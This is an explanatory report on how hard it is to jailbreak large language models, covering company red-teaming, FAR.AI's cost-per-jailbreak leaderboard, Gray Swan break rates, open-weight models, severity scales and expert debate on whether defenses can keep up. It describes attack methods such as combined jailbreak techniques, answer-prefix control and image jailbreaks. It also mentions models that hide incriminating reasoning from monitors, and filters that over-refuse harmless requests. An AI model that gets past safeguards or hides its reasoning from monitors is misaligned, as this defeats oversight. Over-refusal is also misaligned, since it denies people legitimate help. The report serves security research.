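Attacker models had written these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. The comparison therefore exaggerates the improvement, just as old adversarial images made new vision defenses look better than they were. OpenAI partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns of conversation, which is stronger evidence that the improvement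 was real.

Four private red-teaming firms attacked the complete system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the jailbroken model to keep its abilities. OpenAI's own searchers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the attacked model's computation.

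In tests by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. Anthropic's new filters reduced both refusals and flaws, so more safety doesn't always require more refusals, but OpenAI seems to have gained some of its added safety on biology by making Astra's answers less useful.

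Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there when told to. OpenAI studied this mainly out of concern that a model might misbehave on its own, but monitors that rely on the model's reasoning to detect misuse could also lose information.

### Comparison with the vision warning signs

These tests avoid the worst practices in the vision literature. Anthropic and OpenAI both paid or invited people to design attacks for the specific system, and Anthropic described its system's architecture to the bounty participants. The results show no sign of anything like gradient masking. OpenAI's own searchers, who had the most access to Astra, found jailbreaks that outside firms with less access did not.

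Many of the most impressive numbers, such as Anthropic's 95% and OpenAI's 97.3%, still come from static evaluations. Anthropic published its figure the same week the public challenge began, and the challenge ended with a universal jailbreak. The challenge is much stronger evidence of how a system will fare.

Like early adversarial training, patching may protect only against attacks the developer already has. The GPT-5.6 rounds fit this pattern, since the Institute found new universal jailbreaks after OpenAI had dealt with the previous ones. But a patch is more useful to a company than it would have been to a vision researcher, because the attacker has to spend time on every new jailbreak and may lose an account. All the systems the Institute tested failed by the strict standard, though the time needed to break the best of them rose from minutes to hours on at least one topic. Hardly any of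 the broken vision defenses achieved a comparable improvement.

### What closed testing hides

Outsiders can't download and test a hosted system's safeguards, as they can with the models on RobustBench. They can attack the product, but they can't see which layer stopped them, and the company may ban them or change the product the next day. Someone who doubts a published result therefore has no fixed system to check it on.

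The version that experts test may also differ from the one that customers use. The Institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and the programming error in Anthropic's bounty shows that a filter that works can still fail because of the software around it. Private testing before launch can miss such faults when the company introduces them later.

Published red-teaming hours are hard to compare because they depend on the testers' skill, how much the company revealed to them and what counted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic required answers to all ten questions in its bounty and all eight in its public challenge, while OpenAI asked its testers for attacks that worked on "multiple examples" and later added a test of whether the model kept its abilities. The statement that four firms found no qualifying attack in Astra would be more informative if OpenAI had said how many hours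 they spent.

Companies have a good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, since publishing them would help other attackers. That reason doesn't apply to how many hours an attack took, what access the attacker had, what topic it covered, or whether the original finder could still break the system after the patch. If companies reported these details in the same way for every release, outsiders could tell whether a jailbreak that took seven hours in 2025 would take longer today.

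## Comparisons of what it costs to jailbreak different models

Companies report their red-teaming hours in ways that are hard to compare, so outside groups have begun running the same attacks on models from several companies. Some of these groups report how much money, time or computation a jailbreak takes. These figures are more useful than a success rate for judging how many people have the resources to misuse a model.

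### From success rates to prices

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying will spend on average

$$\text{cost of a success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose 2% of jailbreak attempts succeed on each of two models. If an attempt costs 5 cents on the first model and $5 on the second, an attacker will spend an average of $2.50 to jailbreak the first and $250 to jailbreak the second, but a table of success rates would show them as equal.

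*Risk Under Pressure* objects that researchers usually give every attack the same number of queries, although one kind of attack can need orders of magnitude more computation than another. It proposes counting the attacker's cumulative arithmetic operations instead. One advantage over measuring in dollars is that a price cut lowers the dollar figure without making the model any easier to fool. But outsiders can't count the operations inside a closed model, and neither operation counts nor access fees include the attacker's own time.

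### How FAR.AI estimated its prices

The most detailed dollar estimates come from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They ran the tests in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026, through the paid interfaces that customers use.

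The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. They applied these to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests asked for technical details that are dangerous regardless of motive, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

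An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it if it worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and ran the full set of 72 only for those that worked on at least half.

An attack counted as a success only if three automated graders agreed. One checked that the answer complied, another that it addressed the attacker's goal, and the third that it contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Team members then labeled 600 answers by hand. By their labels, the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

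That miss rate makes the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. An attack that really worked on 95% of requests would get a score of about

$$0.95 \times 0.764 + 0.05 \times 0.023 \approx 73\%$$

and would not count. In biology the graders missed a third of successes, so even a perfect attack could have fallen short. Ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did pass in biology, so the graders probably miss fewer of the answers that the strongest attacks produce. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

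### Two models that broke and two that held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search also found, since the two methods ranked the ten model-domain pairs in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93).

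The $58 and $278 figures are what the team spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost to an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, tests the survivors on 103, and stops at the first that passes:

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\big] \times \frac{1}{q} \times r$$

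Here c is the price of one query, s is the share of candidates that pass the screen, and q is the share that pass both tests. The factor r corrects for near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea count as one weakness. Suppose a query costs 3 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 2% pass both tests and r is 2. The attacker then goes through the equivalent of 100 candidates at 17.5 queries each and pays $52.50.

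With the real data, this method puts the price of a jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the simple average but not for the stricter estimate. By the simple average, Grok is weakest in cyber, which FAR.AI prices at $24 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but by the stricter estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

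None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology. (The announcement describes a $58 attack that worked on Grok in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this.) Google's service blocked nearly all plain biology requests before the model started to write, but almost none in the other domains. Like the UK AI Security Institute's tests, this suggests that robustness depends on where a company has put its effort. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that companies began with biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. He added that dangerous biology is easier to separate from legitimate work than dangerous chemistry is.

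The leaderboard shows little about progress at Anthropic and OpenAI, because their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in each of the other domains.

The security company F5 also ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index (F5, 2026). F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5 uses its own tests, so this doesn't show that the newer Grok would pass FAR.AI's. But a quick recovery would fit FAR.AI's view that weak models mainly lack defenses that competitors already use.

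### What the $14,000 figure means

When a test finds no successes, it can still limit how common successes might be. Suppose a share p of all possible attacks would work, and a tester tries 1,500 of them independently. The chance that all 1,500 fail is (1 − p)^1500, which drops to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1500} \approx \frac{3}{1500} = 0.2\%$$

With 95% confidence, fewer than about one attack in 500 works. That limit still allows up to about 200,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations.

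The 1,500 attacks on the leaderboard don't quite meet the conditions for this calculation. Only 1,000 were random draws, which raises the limit to 0.3%. The other 500 reflect one person's judgment about what works, and if that judgment was wrong for a particular model, it was probably wrong for many of the 500. The limit also applies only to combinations of these 67 techniques, not to kinds of attack that the team left out.

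FAR.AI used the same reasoning to get its price of over $14,000, so the figure depends on how much testing the team did. If they had tried twice as many attacks and again found nothing, the minimum price would have roughly doubled without the model being any safer. The more than hundredfold difference in price between the models is therefore partly a result of the testing budget.

The minimum may also overstate the cost to an efficient attacker. Screening candidates first cut the cost of jailbreaking Grok and Gemini by a factor of 5 to 11, yet the report gives the same $14,200 minimum for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with and without screening. If screening saved as much on those models, the minimum would be about $1,300 to $3,000. They would still be much harder to jailbreak than Grok and Gemini, but the gap would be smaller than reported.

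### Attacks that learn from refusals

Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's responses, so their leaderboard is a static evaluation, the kind of test that made so many vision defenses look strong. It is better than most static evaluations because the team built new combinations instead of copying public jailbreaks that companies had probably patched. But nobody designed these attacks specifically to beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

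This limitation doesn't weaken the findings against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a successful attack proves a weakness however simple it was. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that a model is robust, and the UK AI Security Institute did break GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of its own tests, though with more access than a customer has.

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks because each one requires a long search against the live model, which is too expensive to repeat for 1,500 attacks on four models. But a criminal needs only one search against one model. FAR.AI notes that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress.

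The prices also exclude labor, covering only access fees for someone who already has FAR.AI's software. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. If an expert's time is worth $100 an hour, two 40-hour weeks cost $8,000. That is far more than the fees for breaking Grok, but less than FAR.AI's $14,000 minimum for random search. A skilled attacker might therefore break one of the strong models for less than the leaderboard implies.

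Account bans could also raise the cost of a jailbreak, but Gleave considers them weak at present because people can buy replacement accounts from resellers. He suggests that companies require a minimum deposit, so that each ban would cost the attacker money without customers having to prove their identity. With a $50 deposit, for example, an attacker who had 100 accounts banned would lose $5,000.

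FAR.AI reasonably presents the test as a minimum requirement. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks should work reliably in the five domains. Companies can meet the standard with publicly described defenses that at least two competitors already run, so failing it is good evidence of neglect. A model that passes can still have serious weaknesses.

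### Gray Swan's break rates

The AI security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to jailbreak anonymous models, and it uses the attacks they find to test new releases. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The table lists three models from November 2026, with the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent.

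| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Chemical weapons, 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 99.7% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from

$$1 - (1 - 0.014)^{100} = 1 - 0.986^{100} \approx 76\%$$

A failure rate that looks small can therefore still mean that anyone willing to spend an afternoon trying will probably succeed. But a break here means getting one harmful answer, which is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. This difference may help explain why defenses were weaker for biology than for chemistry on all three models, whereas FAR.AI found biology the best defended.

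Independence is doubtful, because attackers differ in skill and tend to reuse whatever works. In Gray Swan's own contest in November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model. If every message had that chance regardless of who sent it, someone who sent only 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, got one, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but successes were clearly concentrated among a minority.

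The same average break rate can come from very different mixes of attackers. Suppose one attacker in ten succeeds on 14% of attempts and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 1.4%, but after 100 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers have succeeded at least once, rather than the 76% expected if every attacker had a 1.4% chance per attempt. The skilled tenth are almost certain to succeed. The average thus overstates the danger from a typical amateur and understates the danger from an expert, who can also pass a working jailbreak on to others.

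In the contest, break rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. By the c/p formula, a break takes about 330 messages on Terra and nine on Nemotron. The best and worst models differ by a large factor here too, though a smaller one than on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A company can raise the cost of a jailbreak by refusing more requests, and FAR.AI's dollar figures don't show when it has. Anthropic's service rejected all the plain harmful requests before Fable 5 wrote anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it gave Fable 5's cyber filters a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block some harmless requests. Gleave found the same caution in biology. When he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system sent his question to a weaker model.

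Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1. The index combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, and gives more weight to the refusals. If the index measured only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

The index draws on four public tests and one that Artificial Analysis developed to see whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids most disputes about what a model should refuse. It doesn't estimate what an attack costs, and the company leaves more sophisticated attacks to later versions. A good score is therefore better evidence of safety in everyday use than of resistance to a determined attacker.

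### Open-weight models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without external filters, which matches what an attacker can do with each kind. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but it tested one of the strongest separately.

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May through the Chinese developer's official service. The model refused every harmful request that they made plainly. They then tried three jailbreaks, with these results:

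| Attacker's effort | What the attacker had to control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The user's message | 100% |
| 45 minutes | Also the standing instructions | 99.6% |
| 150 minutes | Also the start of the model's answer | 99.6% |

The easiest attack was also the most successful. Someone had published it for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. It took 15 minutes of work, which costs $25 at $100 an hour. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of this model to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

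DeepSeek-V4-Pro had looked much safer in other tests. It scored 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks when the cloud company Ubicloud ran attacks from older research. Both tests used fixed sets of old attacks, so the difference came from which attacks the testers chose.

Struppek and colleagues warn that a jailbreak for a downloaded copy of the weights keeps working indefinitely, because DeepSeek can't patch that copy. The result for DeepSeek seems typical of open-weight models. Gleave said that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak one. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

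An attacker who is free to choose will use the cheapest model that can do the job. The price of misuse is therefore

$$\text{price of misuse} = \min_{m \,\in\, \text{capable models}} \text{cost}(m)$$

Even if jailbreaking Fable 5 cost a million dollars, an attacker could jailbreak DeepSeek-V4-Pro for about $25 to do any task within its abilities. Strong safeguards on one company's model therefore make a difference only for tasks that weaker models can't do, and there are fewer of those tasks as open-weight models improve. The answer to whether robustness will plateau can therefore differ between the best-defended model and the capable model that is cheapest to jailbreak.

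### What a jailbreak is worth

An attacker also cares about the quality of the answers, so a jailbreak's low cost is misleading if it makes the model worse at the task. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, after the title of a 2025 paper from ETH Zurich. The loss is hard to measure on questions about weapons because checking the answers would be dangerous, so the Zurich group trained a model to refuse mathematics, jailbroke it, and marked its answers. According to The Cognitive Revolution, accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

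The performance loss from jailbreaking seems to be disappearing in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks, using Claude models from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. More capable models lost less, and the most advanced jailbreaks caused almost no loss.

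Losing a third of a model's accuracy would matter a great deal in a long task, because errors compound. If a jailbreak cuts accuracy on each step from 90% to 60%, the chance of five correct steps in a row falls from 59% to 8%.

The two papers don't directly contradict each other, since the 92% is the worst case on an earlier model trained to refuse one subject, and Zhu and colleagues also found a substantial tax on their smallest model. The type of jailbreak also matters, since the attacks on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.6 had very different effects. Developers would be unwise to rely on the tax as a safeguard, as Timm and colleagues also conclude. But Timm and colleagues' own prices don't fully account for the tax, because their graders checked that answers were detailed and relevant but not that they were correct. The advice from a $58 jailbreak might therefore be wrong.

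### Severity scales

Companies also disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reports what it considers a severe universal jailbreak, one developer may reply that a fix isn't on its roadmap, while another treats the same kind of finding as an emergency. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks.

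After restoring Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each one on four qualities:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
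- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total sets a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, however broad or easy it is.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system of its own. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A shared scale would let outsiders tell whether a company that reports fewer jailbreaks is also reporting less serious ones.

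FAR.AI's dollar figures mostly measure discoverability. They don't measure capability gain, which changes over time even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A closed model's jailbreak also rates lower if an open-weight model can do the same task, although the attacker is no less dangerous.

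## Expert arguments for and against the comparison

Experts have jailbroken every system that the UK AI Security Institute has reported on, but jailbreaking the best systems now takes hours or weeks instead of minutes. These results can support opposite forecasts. Researchers who spent years on adversarial images disagree about which result matters more, largely because they disagree about how closely jailbreaks resemble adversarial images.

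### The case that jailbreaks are harder

Rando and colleagues argue that another decade of research on jailbreaks may bring no meaningful progress, because an easier problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. That "toy" problem is keeping an image classifier accurate when an attacker makes small changes to the pixels, and it has a clear goal and a strict limit on the attacker. Jailbreaks, they argue, are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of the four researchers, Rando and Carlini, work at Anthropic, so some of this pessimism comes from inside a company with unusually strong safeguards.

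Their point about definitions applies to attacks as well as harm. If a user types out a dangerous recipe and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces forbidden text, but the user gains nothing. Few people would call that a jailbreak, yet no agreed rule separates such trivial cases from real ones.

Solutions are harder to find for language models because developers have no exact statement of what the attacker may change. The two image defenses that survived re-evaluation, adversarial training and certification, both start from such a statement. Language model developers instead train against known attacks or against disturbances to the model's internal signals, add separate classifiers, or randomly alter the input. According to Rando and colleagues, none of these methods produces a system whose security anyone can analyze formally.

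Defenses are also harder to evaluate on chatbots than on image classifiers. A tester can check whether a defense has damaged an image classifier by measuring its accuracy on ordinary pictures, but no single measure shows whether a defense has damaged a chatbot. A hosted chatbot may also change without notice between tests.

The argument is strong if a defense has to stop every attack, but weaker for a company that mainly wants to make misuse slow and expensive, which doesn't require an exact definition of harm.

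### Four objections

One of the four objections that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the problem only looks harder because researchers have stopped studying toy problems. On this view, researchers could have put artificial limits on jailbreaks, such as letting the attacker write only a fixed-length prefix, but they chose to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even when "harm" is vaguely defined. For scientific understanding, they recommend returning to narrow problems with exact rules, such as the test that forbade the word "purple", because progress on them can be measured.

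Jailbreaks might also be easier to prevent than image attacks because the forbidden content doesn't depend on the input. A classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, while a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can convey the same knowledge in many ways, including by answering a series of harmless-looking questions. They also doubt that developers can reliably detect harm from a model's internal signals, because attackers beat similar detectors for images. The failure of Circuit Breakers supports this doubt. Anthropic's linear probe has done better so far, though Anthropic uses it alongside a filter that reads the whole exchange.

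A third objection is that layered safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that layers protect users from harmful content, but they worry that complicated, secret systems keep outsiders from testing them. They note that keeping researchers out has led to severe breaches in other areas of computer security. Limited outside testing is a good reason to be less confident in a company's safeguards, though it doesn't show that they are weak.

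Finally, newer models seem harder to attack. The time that the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose fortyfold, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* counts this among several "huge strides". Rando and colleagues answer that developers may have made the average attack less successful but have barely improved the worst case. That criticism is fair for static tests but fits the fortyfold rise less well, because the Institute's experts were looking for the worst case and took much longer to find it.

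### Carlini's warning and Gleave's question

Carlini had given alignment researchers a similar warning in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the talk in which he broke a defense by changing one character. Image researchers had written about 9,000 papers on a task that any five-year-old can do. Carlini called himself "the ghost of Christmas yet to come", there to show alignment researchers what their field would look like in ten years if they repeated the same mistakes.

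Vision researchers also had an advantage that language model researchers would lack. Anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can attack it the same way, so testing an image defense is almost automatic. Ordinary software has no equivalent test, so people have to find its bugs one by one. Carlini expected jailbreaks to be more like software bugs, and feared that the field would fill with defenses nobody could check. He advised his audience to choose problems they could solve without also solving adversarial examples.

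He conceded that image researchers might have set themselves too hard a task by letting the attacker see the whole model and change any pixel. This matters for the forecast because someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't see the model.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text would be easier to defend than images, as some people believed. Carlini said it might be much easier. An image gives the attacker about a million continuous numbers to adjust, while a text might contain a thousand words, each from a list of about 100,000 tokens. But he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model defense, so someone might build a working text defense without being able to prove that it works.

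Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, which shows that skilled attackers can expose weak ones. But Carlini's worry still applies to any defense that survives such attacks.

### Gleave's change of mind

Gleave has since become optimistic about defenses. He worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers had the advantage. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution about the 2026 leaderboard, he said the problem now looks "defense dominant with the right technologies", at least when the attacker wants detailed help over many turns of conversation.

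He gives two reasons. First, an attacker has to get past several different defenses, including the model's own refusals, outside monitors and account bans, and keep getting past them. Second, the model has to do much more for the attacker than a fooled classifier does. An adversarial image succeeds as soon as the classifier outputs one wrong label, but a model helping with a harmful project has to understand what the attacker wants and cooperate for thousands of tokens without any monitor flagging its reasoning or its answers.

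A simple calculation shows why length could help the defender. If a monitor has an independent chance d of noticing something wrong in each exchange, the chance that a conversation of n exchanges goes unnoticed is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If d is 5%, a single question goes unnoticed 95% of the time, but a project that takes 40 exchanges goes unnoticed only 13% of the time. The advantage disappears if the attacker finds a way to hide their intent throughout, because d is then close to zero in every exchange. Gleave's argument therefore depends on harmful intent being hard to hide for long.

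He thinks it is, because someone planning a whole production process will sooner or later ask something revealing, such as how to avoid police attention. Splitting the project into small, innocent questions would hide the purpose, but it would also make the model much less useful. This argument partly answers Rando and colleagues' point about harmless-looking questions, but it is weaker for an expert who needs only a few missing facts.

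FAR.AI's own results raise a difficulty for Gleave's argument. Half of the requests in its leaderboard tests openly stated a harmful aim, and the models refused nearly all of these without a jailbreak. Once testers added a jailbreak, though, those requests were almost as easy to get answered as ones that hid their purpose, so recognizing the intent gave the models almost no extra protection. Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers don't defend against stated intent because an attacker can rephrase the request, but he also thinks they have missed an easy improvement. The requests were mostly single questions, however, and his claim is about long projects.

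Gleave also relies on models revealing their harmful plans. Even when his team can jailbreak a model, he says, "it's really hard to get it to shut up" in its reasoning about the harmful thing it is going to do. If he could have only one layer of defense, he would make the model reason before answering and have a monitor read everything it writes. His second layer would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse. In December 2026, however, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, which makes visible reasoning less reliable to monitor. Monitors can still read the answers, which must contain the harmful help in some form for the attacker to use it.

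Gleave expects a persistent, well-funded expert to break even the best systems, so he isn't claiming that jailbreaks are solved. He also doesn't consider current safeguards strong enough against a government or a rich criminal gang. Rando and colleagues could accept all of that and still say that worst-case robustness has barely improved.

### Where Gleave expects defenses to fail

His main exception is dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. He thinks companies have to answer many of these, and that some people will abuse the answers. Programs that give vetted users more access would only partly help.

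Cybersecurity is the clearest case. Writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is not very different from writing part of an operating system, and AI companies earn much of their money from coding agents. Refusals also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Gleave says, the people analyzing the attack had to use an open-weight model because the closed models refused to help.

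If some misuse is unavoidable, society has to withstand it. Gleave thinks this is possible for software, because AI could help rewrite programs in safer languages and prove them correct. However, he has heard of hospitals that take more than a year to update their systems. He is more pessimistic about biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses, and he expects safeguards there mostly to buy time.

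Gleave's other exception is open-weight models, and Rando and colleagues largely agree with him. They point out that testing a defense against retraining means searching over the model's weights, which are often a thousand times as numerous as the input values in an image attack. Gleave is more hopeful about removing dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did for its open-weight gpt-oss models, so that a jailbreak can extract less dangerous knowledge.

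### Discrete text

The difference that Gleave asked Carlini about is easy to put into numbers. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, studied MiniGPT-4, a small open model in which a picture takes up as much room as 32 tokens of text. They compared the number of possible pictures with the number of possible 32-word texts, using a dictionary of 10,000 words:

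$$256^{3\times 224\times 224} \approx 10^{362{,}507} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (10^4)^{32} = 10^{128}$$

The attacker therefore has far more pictures than texts to choose from, and can follow a gradient through them.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared attacks on a model's text input with attacks that change its internal signals directly, which is roughly what a picture allows. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker needed about eight tokens of text to dictate one token of output, but only a twenty-fourth of one token's worth of internal signals. But for each bit of input the attacker controlled, the two attacks were equally strong to within a factor of two.

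If that holds for larger models, text is safer mainly because there is usually less of it. By Carlini's figures, each token carries about 16.6 bits, so a thousand tokens carry roughly 17,000 bits, compared with 1.2 million for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. A prompt would need about 72,500 tokens to match the picture, and leading chatbots accept longer prompts. An attacker would still struggle to search through so many possible texts without a smooth gradient to follow.

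### Image inputs as a test

Many language models now accept images, so researchers can compare text and image attacks on similar models. The early results strongly supported the idea that text is easier to defend. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make small open models produce toxic phrases. Against Vicuna, a model trained to avoid such language, the better of two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time when given 30 tokens. Ordinary projected gradient descent on an image succeeded every time against three models that accept images.

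They then checked whether the text attacks had failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. After the word "Barack", for example, a language model nearly always writes "Obama", but a few unusual openings make it write something else. They used brute force to collect cases like this with a known solution, then ran the text attacks on them. The better attack solved 11% of the cases, and only 31% with ten times as many tokens. Weak attacks therefore explained much of the models' apparent robustness to text attacks, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would succeed. By 2025 Nasr and colleagues had shown that they do, mostly without the target model's gradients.

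Pictures could act as universal jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues optimized one picture to make a model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. With that picture in the conversation, the model also complied with harmful requests on different subjects. A comparable text attack took about 12 times as much computation.

All these attackers had the model's weights. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open models to see whether an image optimized to jailbreak one model also works on others, as an attack on a hosted model would require. The images always jailbroke the model they were optimized on, usually within 500 steps, but almost never worked on another. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight and no others. Images transferred well only when the attacker had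 several near-copies of the target. Adversarial images had transferred between classifiers much more easily, so hiding the weights protects a chatbot better than it protected a classifier.

More recent attacks don't need the weights. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested six newer models with four methods that convey a harmful request through a picture's meaning in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026). They compared each method with a text version, and the image version did better in 11 of 23 comparisons. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the best image method and the best text method got a useful answer within a few tries.

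| Model | Best image method | Best text method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 24.5% |

Attack success varies much more between models than between image and text attacks. The largest gap between image and text, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, may be partly an artifact, because Azulay and colleagues give no result on that model for the text method that worked best on GPT-5.2. They warn that many image attacks failed because the model misunderstood the picture, so these attacks could become more effective as models improve.

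Because text is discrete, attackers who have a model's weights find it harder to use gradients against it. But most people who attack hosted models don't have the weights and rely instead on the meaning of their prompts, which they can convey about equally well in words or pictures. The difference between text and images therefore makes further progress in defending against jailbreaks slightly more likely than the record of image defenses suggests, though it helps much less than it seemed to in 2023.

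### Unlimited inputs

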